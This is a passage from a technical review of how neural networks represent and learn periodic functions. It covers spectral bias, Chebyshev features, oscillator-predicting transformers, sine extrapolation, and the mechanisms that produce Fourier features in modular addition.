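
K(θ) = cos θ · (π − θ)/2π.

A network kernel that depends only on the angle θ between two inputs on the unit circle is a sum of cosines of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on. The dot product of the inputs is cos θ, and the sum is a Chebyshev series in that variable. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) states the general rule that Gegenbauer polynomials replace Chebyshev polynomials on higher-dimensional spheres. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) uses the expansion for deeper networks too.

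The coefficients set the speed of learning. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error at frequency k by 1 − ηλ_k, where η is the learning rate and λ_k is proportional to the coefficient of cos kθ. A large coefficient makes this factor smaller, so the error disappears sooner. Basri and colleagues found these coefficients for a network without bias terms (the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs):

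| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.250 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.006 |

The sixth harmonic should therefore take about 18 times as long to learn as the second. The network can't learn the third or fifth at all, because both are missing from the Fourier series of ReLU(cos θ). Every neuron outputs a rotated and scaled copy of that function, so no sum of their outputs contains either harmonic.

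Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden neurons to 51 points on the curve cos 3θ. Its output passed through all the points but was very inaccurate between the points, because it was made of even harmonics. The same kind of network fitted cos 4θ well. Adding biases solves the problem, because a bias changes where ReLU cuts off the wave, and this creates odd harmonics.

The theory predicts that learning time grows as k² for high frequencies. In four kinds of network, including one with ten hidden layers, the measured exponent was between 1.94 and 2.15. The coefficients also depend on the architecture. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) finds that networks which multiply features together learn high harmonics faster than standard ReLU networks.

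This bias towards low frequencies does not apply to modular addition with one-hot inputs, because those inputs don't lie on a circle at the start of training. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo a prime also changes one frequency into another but leaves the addition task the same, so no frequency is inherently slow to learn. Yip and colleagues found that key frequencies across their trained networks were spread roughly evenly over all possible values.

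### Polynomials built in by the designer

Designers also give networks Chebyshev polynomials as inputs, because these approximate smooth functions well. Ke and colleagues add Chebyshev polynomials of an image's coordinates to the usual Fourier inputs. On one photograph, this raised the reconstruction's signal-to-noise ratio from 26.2 to 33.0 decibels. In a simpler test with one-dimensional curves, Chebyshev inputs worked better for smooth functions and Fourier inputs for rapidly varying ones.

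A network trained with both Chebyshev and wave inputs reproduced an image's broad structure when the waves were switched off, and its fine detail when the Chebyshev inputs were switched off. This is causal evidence that the network uses Chebyshev polynomials, though its designers supplied them as inputs.

The first layer in *Chebyshev Feature Neural Network for Accurate Function Approximation* (Xu, Chen and Xiu, 2024) computes cos(α arccos x) with a trainable α, which gives a Chebyshev polynomial only when α is a whole number. On a rapidly oscillating function, replacing this layer with an ordinary one raised the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻². This shows that the layer is useful, but not that training tends to produce whole-number values of α. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) instead fixes the harmonics at whole-number multiples and trains their amplitudes.

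Some papers build Chebyshev polynomials into a network only to prove what a network of a certain size can compute. *Neural Networks for Singular Perturbations* (2024) constructs a network that forms higher-degree polynomials from lower-degree ones using T_{m+n} = 2T_mT_n − T_{|m−n|}. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) constructs one that computes each polynomial from the previous two. Neither construction shows that training would find such weights.

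### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary network has a trainable number on each connection and a fixed activation function in each neuron. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has a trainable function on each connection, and its neurons only add. In a Chebyshev KAN, each of these functions is a sum

c_0T_0(x) + c_1T_1(x) + … + c_dT_d(x),

sometimes with an extra term, and training sets the coefficients. Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah (2026), in *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, calculate the polynomials with the recurrence, because the derivative of the equivalent formula cos(n arccos x) is unbounded at −1 and 1.

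One study compared a Chebyshev KAN, a KAN built from splines (piecewise polynomials) and an ordinary network on five differential equations. The Chebyshev KAN had the lowest error on one equation, tied for the lowest on another and had the highest on the other three. It used at most 245 parameters, compared with 8,513 for the ordinary network, but much smaller ordinary networks were also competitive. Chebyshev polynomials are therefore a reasonable choice for such problems, but these results are no reason to expect that networks would generally learn them in training.

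Azarpour (2026), in *RecKAN*, made the choice of polynomials itself trainable. The network generates its polynomials from R_0 = 0 and R_1 = 1 with the recurrence

R_{n+1}(x) = (Ax² + Bx + C)R_n(x) + (Dx + E)R_{n−1}(x),

and training adjusts the five coefficients. With B = 2, E = −1 and the others at zero, this is the Chebyshev recurrence. The starting values 0 and 1 make it produce a close relative of the T_n, the Chebyshev polynomials of the second kind. The network also rescales each polynomial to a maximum of 1 over the current batch of data. If the inputs reach −1 or 1, this rescaling turns the sequence into 1, x, 2x² − 1 and so on, the usual Chebyshev polynomials.

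Azarpour started two function-fitting runs near this recurrence, but not exactly at it:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev recurrence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Starting point | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After the two-dimensional task | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| After the one-dimensional task | 0.34 | 1.79 | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.86 |

On the two-dimensional task, the coefficients stayed close to their initial values, so D and E, which had started at the wrong values, remained away from their Chebyshev values. On the one-dimensional task, the coefficients drifted, and D and E moved most of the way to their Chebyshev values. However, A became positive, which lets the degree grow by up to two at each step and takes the recurrence outside the Chebyshev family.

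In three image classifiers, A ended between 1.0 and 1.4, further from the Chebyshev value of 0. Azarpour describes these changes as observations and does not claim that they caused the networks' accuracy. Testing whether training favours the Chebyshev recurrence would need many runs that start far from it.

On four classification datasets, the trainable recurrence outperformed a fixed Chebyshev basis by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. On a forecasting task, its error was less than a third of the Chebyshev KAN's, but splines did almost as well as the recurrence.

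### The closest learned cases

The nearest thing to a learned Chebyshev polynomial in modular addition is the weaker wave at twice each neuron's main frequency in the networks of Yip and colleagues. Their main network has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and this doubled wave is the second-strongest wave in almost every neuron's input. It is at frequency 24 for neurons at 12, and at 15 for neurons at 22, since 44 is equivalent to 15 with a modulus of 59. In networks from other random starting points, about 84% of neurons followed this pattern. The doubled wave is present before ReLU, so training must have put it in the weights.

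Its phase is approximately twice the main phase plus half a turn. If the main wave from the number a is x = cos(wa + φ), the doubled wave is therefore

cos(2wa + 2φ + π) = −cos(2(wa + φ)) = −T_2(x).

Each number thus contributes a multiple of x minus a smaller multiple of T_2(x) to the neuron's input.

This second wave makes up for the signal that the pizza algorithm loses near half a turn through its factor |cos(δ/2)|, where δ is the angle between the two inputs. Yip and colleagues calculate that the doubled wave adds a positive multiple of

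−cos δ · cos(w(a + b − c)).

When the inputs are half a turn apart, −cos δ is 1, so the correct answer c = a + b still receives the highest score. When the inputs are equal, −cos δ is −1, which slightly weakens an already strong signal. At the right strength, the correction would narrow the combined factor's range from 0–1 to about 0.42–0.72. The logits would then depend much less on the difference between the inputs, as in the clock algorithm.

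The network has learned a useful second harmonic, which can be written as T_2 of the main wave. But the neurons receive this harmonic directly from the embedding, and no part of the network computes it from the main wave. The phase relation only means that the combined wave is symmetric about a point in its cycle. There is little sign of a longer Chebyshev series. Neurons at frequency 12 have a matching third harmonic at 36, but neurons at frequency 18 already use that wave as their second harmonic. The fourth-strongest waves follow no pattern.

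Training came closer to producing Chebyshev structure in a task that isn't periodic. Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*, studied a network in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a method that minimizes a function by repeatedly moving in the direction that reduces it. Training sets the size of each step. The learned sizes varied from layer to layer in a way conventional theory did not explain, but they qualitatively matched a sequence derived from Chebyshev polynomials.

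On a quadratic problem, a gradient descent step of size γ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − γλ. Several steps multiply it by a polynomial in λ, and the best step sizes make this a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which has the smallest possible maximum size over the range of curvatures. With curvatures between 1 and 9, two equal steps of 0.2 leave up to 64% of the error, while Chebyshev steps of 0.46 and 0.13 leave at most 47%.

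In a follow-up, *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (2020), Takabe and Wadayama report that Chebyshev steps also explain the learned step sizes well numerically. Nobody had programmed these step sizes into the network, but its design already ensured that the result would be a polynomial. The Chebyshev form came from minimizing the worst-case error, not from converting one cosine into another.

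No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether ordinary networks discover Chebyshev polynomials when trained on periodic tasks. Such a test would fit Chebyshev polynomials to the responses of trained neurons and compare how well they, splines, powers and Fourier modes predict responses to new inputs. Chebyshev polynomials and powers fit equally well up to the same degree, so comparing those two could only show which needs fewer terms.

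## Oscillators and sine waves beyond the training range

A network can fit the shape of a periodic signal over the training range without learning its period. Testing it on inputs outside that range can show whether it has learned the period. A weight on a spring is a convenient test case because its motion follows exact physical rules, which researchers can look for inside the network.

### How transformers predict an oscillator

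Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, an idealized weight on a spring. Each series lists the position x and velocity v at 65 equally spaced times, and the network predicts each pair from the earlier ones. The frequency ω, the time step Δt and the starting point vary from series to series, so the network has to infer the motion from those earlier pairs. They trained 25 networks, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers.

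Without friction, the rates of change of x and v are the product of a matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0), and the current state (x, v). Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways of getting from one state to the next:

- A linear multistep method combines several earlier states and their rates of change. The quantity it needs is AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion applies successive powers of AΔt to the latest state and adds up the results. They looked for the third power.
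- The matrix exponential e^{AΔt} is the sum of the complete Taylor series. Multiplying the latest state by it gives the next state exactly.

The rows of the matrix exponential are (cos θ, sin θ/ω) and (−ω sin θ, cos θ), where θ = ωΔt is the angle that the oscillation covers in one step. The other two methods are accurate only for small steps, but the training data included steps of up to a full cycle. If the weight starts at rest at x = 1 and θ is 60 degrees, the next position is 0.5, and a Taylor expansion that stops at the third power gives 0.45. At 180 degrees, the correct position is −1 and the expansion gives −3.93.

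A network that uses one of these methods should hold the corresponding quantity in its hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues trained linear probes to read each quantity from the hidden states, and reverse probes to predict the hidden states from each quantity. They then replaced a real hidden state with the predicted one and ran the rest of the network.

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
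|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe fit (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of probe fit with network performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of hidden-state variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The first two rows give correlational evidence, and the last gives the strongest causal evidence. Guessing is easy to beat here because it means always predicting the average, but the matrix exponential's replacements also had errors about ten times smaller than the others'. In two networks, the hidden state was also computed for a different time step to see whether the predictions would change accordingly. This again worked best with the matrix exponential.

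Interventions of this kind often fail even on simpler tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers to infer w in y = wx, then tried to set w to 0.5 inside each one. They fully succeeded in only four.

The moderate scores of the other two methods may be a by-product of the matrix exponential, because artificial hidden states generated from it alone gave similar scores for AΔt and its third power. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, though perhaps not on its own.

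The evidence is much weaker for oscillators with friction. The best probe fit for the matrix exponential was 0.54, barely above the 0.51 for the multistep method, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks may use a method that was not among their candidates. Networks trained only on oscillations that die away could also predict motion with so much friction that it never oscillates. This suggests that they learned a rule for advancing one step at a time, since a formula made of decaying sines and cosines would not apply to motion that never oscillates.

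The frictionless networks also made accurate predictions at frequencies outside the training range. This required less extrapolation than it seems to, because θ had already covered the whole circle during training.

### The same motion as a Chebyshev recurrence

There is a shorter exact rule that was not among the candidates. The identity behind the Chebyshev polynomials applies directly to a cosine sampled at equal time steps:

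x_{t+1} = 2cos(ωΔt)x_t − x_{t−1}.

At 60 degrees a step, 2cos(ωΔt) is 1, so each value is the previous one minus the one before that. Starting from 1 and 0.5, the rule gives −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which completes the cycle. The whole sequence matches the Chebyshev polynomials T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, evaluated at 0.5. The rule holds for any amplitude and starting phase and uses only positions, not velocities. Three consecutive positions are enough to find its one coefficient, as long as the middle one isn't zero.

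The matrix exponential produces the same positions through a different calculation. With ω = 1, it takes the state (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.87), then (−0.5, −0.87), then (−1, 0). Every frictionless trajectory obeys both rules, so accurate predictions are not evidence for one over the other.

The experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues don't separate the two rules either. A network that stored only cos θ would probably have produced a similar ranking, because cos θ is an entry of the matrix exponential, while AΔt and its third power contain no cosine. Like the recurrence, the multistep method combines several earlier states, but its low scores don't count against the recurrence, because the probe tested for AΔt and the recurrence uses 2cos θ.

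Two tests could distinguish the recurrence from the matrix exponential. The first would probe the hidden states for sin θ/ω and −ω sin θ, which only the matrix exponential needs, and then alter those values. The second would change the second-to-last position in a long series without changing the latest position or velocity. If the network uses the recurrence, raising that position by 0.1 should lower the next predicted position by 0.1. If it uses the matrix exponential, the change should affect the prediction only through the network's estimates of ω and Δt, which also depend on the rest of the series.

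Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, ran this second kind of test on a related task. Their transformers continue sequences of remainders modulo 127 that follow the rule

q_t = a_1q_{t−1} + a_2q_{t−2}.

The oscillator's recurrence has the same form, with a_2 = −1. The first two values determine the entire sequence, so a network could compute its answer from the beginning of the sequence and ignore the latest values. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the early values with random numbers and left only a short stretch at the end that followed the rule. Networks that had learned two rules, and had to infer which one applied, still continued the sequence correctly at least 98% of the time.

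In another version, each step has a tag identifying the rule. When all the values were randomized, the four networks trained on complete sequences applied the tagged rule to the two latest values every time. Half of the networks trained with some values hidden did not do so consistently.

In the same study, a linear probe on the second layer of two-layer networks could identify which of the two rules was active. Probes on single-layer networks stayed close to chance even though these networks also applied the right rule, so the networks were using information that the probes couldn't detect.

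Chen and colleagues also found that networks don't always learn the rule that generated the data. A sequence in which each value is the sum of the previous three also satisfies q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}. Starting from 1, 2, 3, the next values are 6, 11 and 20, and 20 = 2 × 11 − 2. This shortcut uses two values where the original rule uses three, but it needs one more step of history, so it can't make the first prediction. When such a shortcut was available early in the sequence, the networks learned it readily and had difficulty learning the original rule. A network trained on oscillators could also learn any of several equivalent rules, and probing for one of them doesn't rule out the others.

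### Sine curves outside the training range

A network that sees the recent past of an oscillation can continue it step by step, but one that computes sin x from x alone has no earlier values to work from. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained an MLP with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Relative to the average size of sin x, its average error was 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% outside it, compared with 100% for answering 0 everywhere.

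The training range contains exactly one cycle, so nothing in the data shows that the curve repeats. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin x stays within 1.1% of the sine over that range, but at 3π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when two functions are close enough on the training range, relative to the noise in the data, no test confined to that range can reliably determine which one produced the data.

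The right continuation therefore requires an assumption, either built into the network's design or drawn from other data. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the polynomial instead, it continued those as a sine too.

A network can fail to extrapolate a sine wave even after training on several cycles. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained a transformer on sin x from −3π to 3π, which is three full cycles. It fitted the curve within that range but failed outside it, as did FANformer, a transformer with a built-in Fourier module for periodic data. The number format may have contributed, since the networks received x as a string of characters such as +3.1415926. From 10 upwards, x has a second digit before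 the decimal point, which no training example had.

Liu and colleagues also combined two repeating sequences of digits by adding them position by position and keeping the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 combine to 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The transformer got 94.7% of digits right for pairs of cycle lengths it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 29.8% for pairs held out from the middle of the training range and 22.6% for cycle lengths outside it. Increasing the layers from three to seven raised these last two figures to 57.2% and 32.7%.

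Single repeating sequences were much easier. A transformer trained on cycle lengths of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 also continued sequences of cycle length 7 with high accuracy. It used rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. A model can do this task without sine waves by copying the digit from one cycle earlier, so continuing a periodic sequence correctly is weak evidence of a Fourier representation.

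Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to rotary encoding, which they argue cannot represent periodic rules in general. They acknowledge that their argument covers only the position encoding. Transformers that learn modular addition compute a periodic rule with their attention and neurons, so the argument doesn't rule out a transformer learning the other tasks too.

### Letting the network choose the frequency

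When Aguilar and colleagues gave their MLP sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error outside the training range fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. But the researchers had supplied the period, and one of the inputs was already the answer. Making the frequency trainable is a better test of whether training can find a period.

In one labelling task, the right label depends only on a token's position modulo a period P. The labels come from a fixed random table, and the tokens carry no information. The networks trained on positions spanning four periods and then had to label the next two periods. When the position encoding was a sine and cosine of period exactly P, a transformer mislabelled at most 0.2% of the new positions, for values of P from 64 to 512. With four trainable frequencies, it made no errors on the training positions, but its average error rate on the new ones was between 33% and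 67%.

The runs behind those averages appear to have either extrapolated perfectly or failed completely. At period 64, the mean of 66.7% and standard deviation of 47.1 over three runs are what we would expect from one success and two failures. The figures for period 128 fit two successes and one failure. Training can therefore find a frequency that works, but not reliably. With only one trainable frequency, the transformer often could not fit even the training positions.

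Another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues suggests why training does not correct a wrong frequency. They gave a network sines and cosines of a slightly wrong frequency, trained it on one period and tested it on the next:

| Frequency supplied (correct value: 1) | Error in the training period | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
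| 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |

A frequency of 0.90 fits the training period at least as well as the correct frequency of 1.00. Over one period its sine and cosine trace 324 degrees of a circle, so each input has its own point and the network can learn any value there. One period later, each input is 36 degrees away from where it should be. A frequency of 1.10 traces 396 degrees, so some inputs with different answers share a point, which causes errors during training. The training loss therefore helps detect a frequency that is too high but is little help in detecting one that is too low.

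Data from just beyond the training range help identify a sine wave. Aguilar and colleagues compared two methods for choosing among sine waves, two polynomials and a straight line as models of noisy samples from half a cycle of sin x. Cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out parts of the training range, selected the sine waves in 81% of trials. Testing on the next half cycle selected them in every trial.

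A few networks did find the period without any position encoding. S4D is a sequence model that updates an internal state by a linear recurrence, so its state can oscillate. With 16 state values per channel, it labelled sequences of period 512 perfectly, including at positions not seen in training. With 64 values, the average error was 79.4% even on the training positions, and with 256 it was 98.0%, so the networks with larger states mostly failed to fit the training data.

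### Why remainders are easier than an unbounded line

Networks can apply periodic structure to new inputs much more easily in modular addition, especially if their neurons are periodic. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer that add m numbers modulo p, where the input records how often each number occurs. They prove that two neurons with sine activations and bias terms are enough for sums of any length.

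If S is the ordinary sum, one neuron computes sin(2πS/p), and the other computes cos(2πS/p) by adding a quarter turn to the same input. The output weights then give candidate c the score cos(2π(S − c)/p), as in the clock algorithm at frequency 1. Because a sine repeats after every full turn, the size of S makes no difference.

To add m numbers modulo p, a ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons, or 83 for 1,000 numbers modulo 10. Without bias terms, it also cannot add correctly for two values of m that have different remainders modulo p. An input of m ones is m times the input for a single one, so every neuron's output and every score are m times as large. The highest-scoring answer is therefore the same for every m, although the correct answer is m modulo p.

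Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks without bias terms on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811 numbers. With enough training data, the sine networks stayed nearly perfect, while the ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and fell to chance on longer sums. The missing bias terms put the ReLU networks at a disadvantage, but a one-layer transformer also needed fewer examples with sine activations than with ReLU.

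The finite set of inputs in modular addition explains more of the contrast with the failures on sin x than sine activations do, because networks with ordinary activations also learn modular addition. In the modulus-113 experiments of Nanda and colleagues, training on 30% of the pairs is enough for each number to appear about 34 times in each position, so the test pairs are new combinations of numbers that appeared in training. If a number had been missing from training, the network would have had no basis for placing it on the circle, because one-hot inputs contain no information about which numbers are neighbours. Chen and colleagues' networks were likewise trained on all 127 remainders and tested only on new combinations of them.

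The training data also include examples of the wrap-around, such as 112 + 1 = 0. Any frequency from 1 to 112 works, whereas sin x has only one correct frequency. The network learns a separate embedding for each number, so an error in the angle for 5 need not mean a larger error for 100. For sin x, the network multiplies x by a frequency, so a 1% error in that frequency puts the output half a cycle off after 50 cycles. Small errors in the angles can still add up in very long sums, such as those of 811 numbers.

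Unbounded inputs also make a sine so flexible that fitting the training data is little evidence of how it will behave on other inputs. Huang and Li cite a classical result about the sign of sin(an), where n is a whole number and a is the only trainable parameter. Any pattern of plus and minus signs, however long, can be produced on some set of whole numbers by some value of a. When the whole numbers are bounded, a sine network's capacity grows only roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

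Writing a continuous input in binary can make the line of possible inputs more like a finite set. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) scaled x to lie between 0 and 1 and gave an ordinary MLP the first 16 binary digits of x. They trained it on x below 0.7 and tested it on the rest. For a sine with about 22.6 cycles over the whole range, the error was 0.018, where always predicting the average would give an error of 1. When the inputs were instead sines and cosines of frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the error was 0.972. With x itself as the input, the network could not fit even the training range, as expected from its bias towards slowly varying functions.

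Both encodings extrapolated almost perfectly with 24 cycles, but this result is less impressive. All the inputs except the first binary digit and the slowest wave repeat after half the range, so a network that ignores those exceptions will repeat what it learned half a range earlier. With 24 cycles, half the range is exactly 12 cycles, so the repeated output is correct. With 22.6 cycles, it would have an error of 1.66, so the binary network must have done something else.

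The method fails if training stops at 0.5 or below, because the first binary digit is then always 0. If training goes past 0.5, every digit takes both values during training, and the test inputs are new combinations of familiar digits, much as in modular addition. This can't be the whole explanation, because the binary network did much worse near some odd numbers of cycles, with an error of 0.29 at 17. The network also cannot make predictions past x = 1, and Powell and colleagues do not know what mechanism produces its predictions.

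## Why training arrives at sinusoids, and what happens during grokking

A network with enough neurons can solve modular addition without using sinusoids, by storing the answer to every pair of inputs separately. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues construct a network that fits every pair although its weights are not sparse in Fourier terms. So the existence of a Fourier solution doesn't explain why training finds it. Researchers have attributed this result to the symmetry of the addition table, to the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, and to competition between frequencies inside each neuron. All these explanations involve the product of three sinusoid strengths.

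### What shifting the inputs leaves unchanged

A network with one-hot inputs starts with no order among the numbers. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that randomly renaming all the numbers does not change how hard addition is to learn by gradient descent, because this only reorders the network's random starting weights. Any tendency to learn sinusoids must therefore come from the addition table.

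The table has a symmetry. If we raise a and the answer by the same amount, every line of it remains true: 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113 becomes 101 + 20 = 8. Suppose that a pattern q over the numbers has the property that shifting it by one step only multiplies it by a constant ω:

q(n + 1) = ωq(n).

Then q(n) = ωⁿq(0). The pattern repeats after p steps, so ω^p = 1, which means ω = e^{2πik/p} for some integer k. The patterns are therefore the complex Fourier modes, cos(2πkn/p) + i sin(2πkn/p). In real numbers, a shift mixes the cosine and sine of one frequency but never introduces another frequency.

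Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, connect this to training. They expand the gradient of a two-layer network for small weights and find that the training data enter its leading term through these shifts. Each neuron has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the answer. Let u_k, v_k and w_k be the strengths of frequency k in these three sets, written as complex numbers with a size and a phase. To leading order,

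du_k/dt = C·w_k·v̄_k − λu_k,

where C is a constant, λ is the weight decay and the bar reverses the phase. The equations for v_k and w_k have the same form. No other frequency appears in them, so each frequency grows or shrinks independently of the rest.

To check the approximation, Wang and colleagues trained a small network with modulus 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the equations gave the same one. The researchers also applied the method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. XOR's shifts preserve Hadamard patterns, up to a factor, instead of sine waves. These patterns consist only of +1 and −1. The neurons that grew during training concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. This supports the argument better than another set of sine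 waves would, because the argument predicted a different result for a different table.

The leading term comes from the curvature of the activation function at zero, the part that behaves like x². Networks with a linear activation or with tanh, which has no such part, generalised poorly in their experiments, while x² and ReLU worked. (The expansion doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero.)

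Symmetry alone does not produce single-frequency neurons. A complete lookup table is just as symmetric under shifts, and the equations allow a neuron to contain any mixture of frequencies. Leaving some pairs out of the training set breaks the symmetry, although Wang and colleagues show that the resulting error is zero on average and bound its variance. The symmetry argument does establish that frequencies are the units in which early training proceeds.

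### The widest margin

A network's margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, at the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Making all the weights larger widens every margin, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. Morwani and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about cross-entropy loss, which the networks in these experiments usually minimise. The theorem says that with a very weak penalty on weight size, the best possible solution approaches the widest margin for its total weight size. They then work out which networks have that margin.

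For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution to candidate c is (u_a + v_b)²w_c. Averaged over all pairs, the terms u_a² and v_b² do nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones, because each depends on only one input. Only the cross term 2u_av_bw_c matters. Its contribution to the average margin is proportional to

Σ |u_k||v_k||w_k| cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w),

where the φ's are the phases at frequency k.

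This sum is larger when a neuron concentrates on one frequency. Suppose the squared strengths in a neuron can add up to at most 1. If the neuron uses a single frequency, with the total shared equally among the three sets of weights, each strength is 0.577 and their product is 0.192. If it splits the same total equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.408 and the two products add up to only 0.136. The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, the rule Gromov built into a network by hand.

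Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the widest margin consists of single-frequency neurons and uses every available frequency. For some groups, including the permutations of five objects, the same method gives one irreducible representation per neuron.

The theorem assumes squaring neurons, all p² pairs in the training set, and an unusual measure of weight size, the L₂,₃ norm. This norm cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and its contribution to the sum of cubes by 8, so the norm favours neither large nor small neurons. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared weights, so its penalty would grow only 4 times, which would favour a few very large neurons. For ReLU neurons, doubling the weights multiplies both the output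 and the ordinary penalty by 4, so ordinary weight decay is the natural match.

In networks trained with modulus 71 that satisfied the assumptions, nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. In *Where Do Features Come From?*, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) describe the ReLU weights as periodic but not smooth and suspect that ReLU is the cause.

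The number of frequencies is a larger discrepancy. The theorem requires all 56 frequencies at modulus 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five. MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, the architecture the theorem was written for, do use all of them. The theorem explains single-frequency neurons and the phase rule, but not why transformers use only a few key frequencies.

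*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers. The activation becomes x^k, the norm becomes L₂,ₖ₊₁, and the output phase is the sum of all k input phases. The proof requires a width of 2^{2k−2}(p − 1), which quadruples with each additional number, though a smaller width may also suffice. For four numbers modulo 47, the formula gives 2,944, and a trained network of exactly that width had cosine-shaped weights. Li and colleagues also found that grokking became weaker as k increased.

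### Competition inside a neuron

The margin theorem describes the best network but not how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that while the weights are very small, lowering the loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin. Training therefore increases the product of wave strengths in each neuron from the start.

The analysis concerns a network with squaring neurons in which a and b share the same input weights. At each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in a neuron's input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the misalignment, meaning twice the input phase minus the output phase. Apart from a common factor,

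dα/dt = 2αβ cos D,  dβ/dt = α² cos D,  dD/dt = −(4β − α²/β) sin D.

If α starts out √2 times as large as β, it stays so, and we can describe both with a single size r. In suitable units of time the equations become

dr/dt = r² cos D,  dD/dt = −r sin D.

The growth rate contains r², so doubling a wave's size makes it grow four times as fast, and an early lead keeps widening. Waves also grow faster when they are well aligned, and their misalignment shrinks during training. The table shows how three frequencies in one neuron change.

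| Frequency | Misalignment at start | Size at start | Size at time 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 0° | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| C | 90° | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Frequency A starts only 25% larger than B but ends up 26 times as large. Frequency C starts out largest but does not come to dominate, because poor alignment delays its growth. In a real network the growth slows once the weights are no longer small, but by then one frequency already dominates.

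The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. They prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. Different neurons have different winners, so a wide MLP ends up covering every frequency. The equations do not cover transformers, where all the neurons read from one shared embedding. Frequencies there may have to compete across the whole network, which could leave fewer of them.

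They also found that squaring neurons often make training unstable in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the others. ReLU networks train more reliably, but their frequencies are not fully independent. A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency k also develops weak waves in its input weights at 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples of k.

### Assembling solutions from parts

Tian's *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* describes the solutions algebraically for networks with squaring neurons and squared error. The loss depends on the weights only through products of three wave strengths, summed over all neurons. A network solves the task if these sums are 1 at every frequency for the useful wave, in a + b − c, and 0 for all unwanted waves.

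Tian defines addition and multiplication for networks. Adding two networks places their neurons side by side, which adds their sums. Multiplying them creates a neuron for every pair of neurons, one from each network, and multiplies the pair's wave strengths, which multiplies the networks' sums. These operations form a semi-ring, a system with addition and multiplication but no subtraction. Since zero times anything is zero, the product of two networks lacks every unwanted wave that either one lacks.

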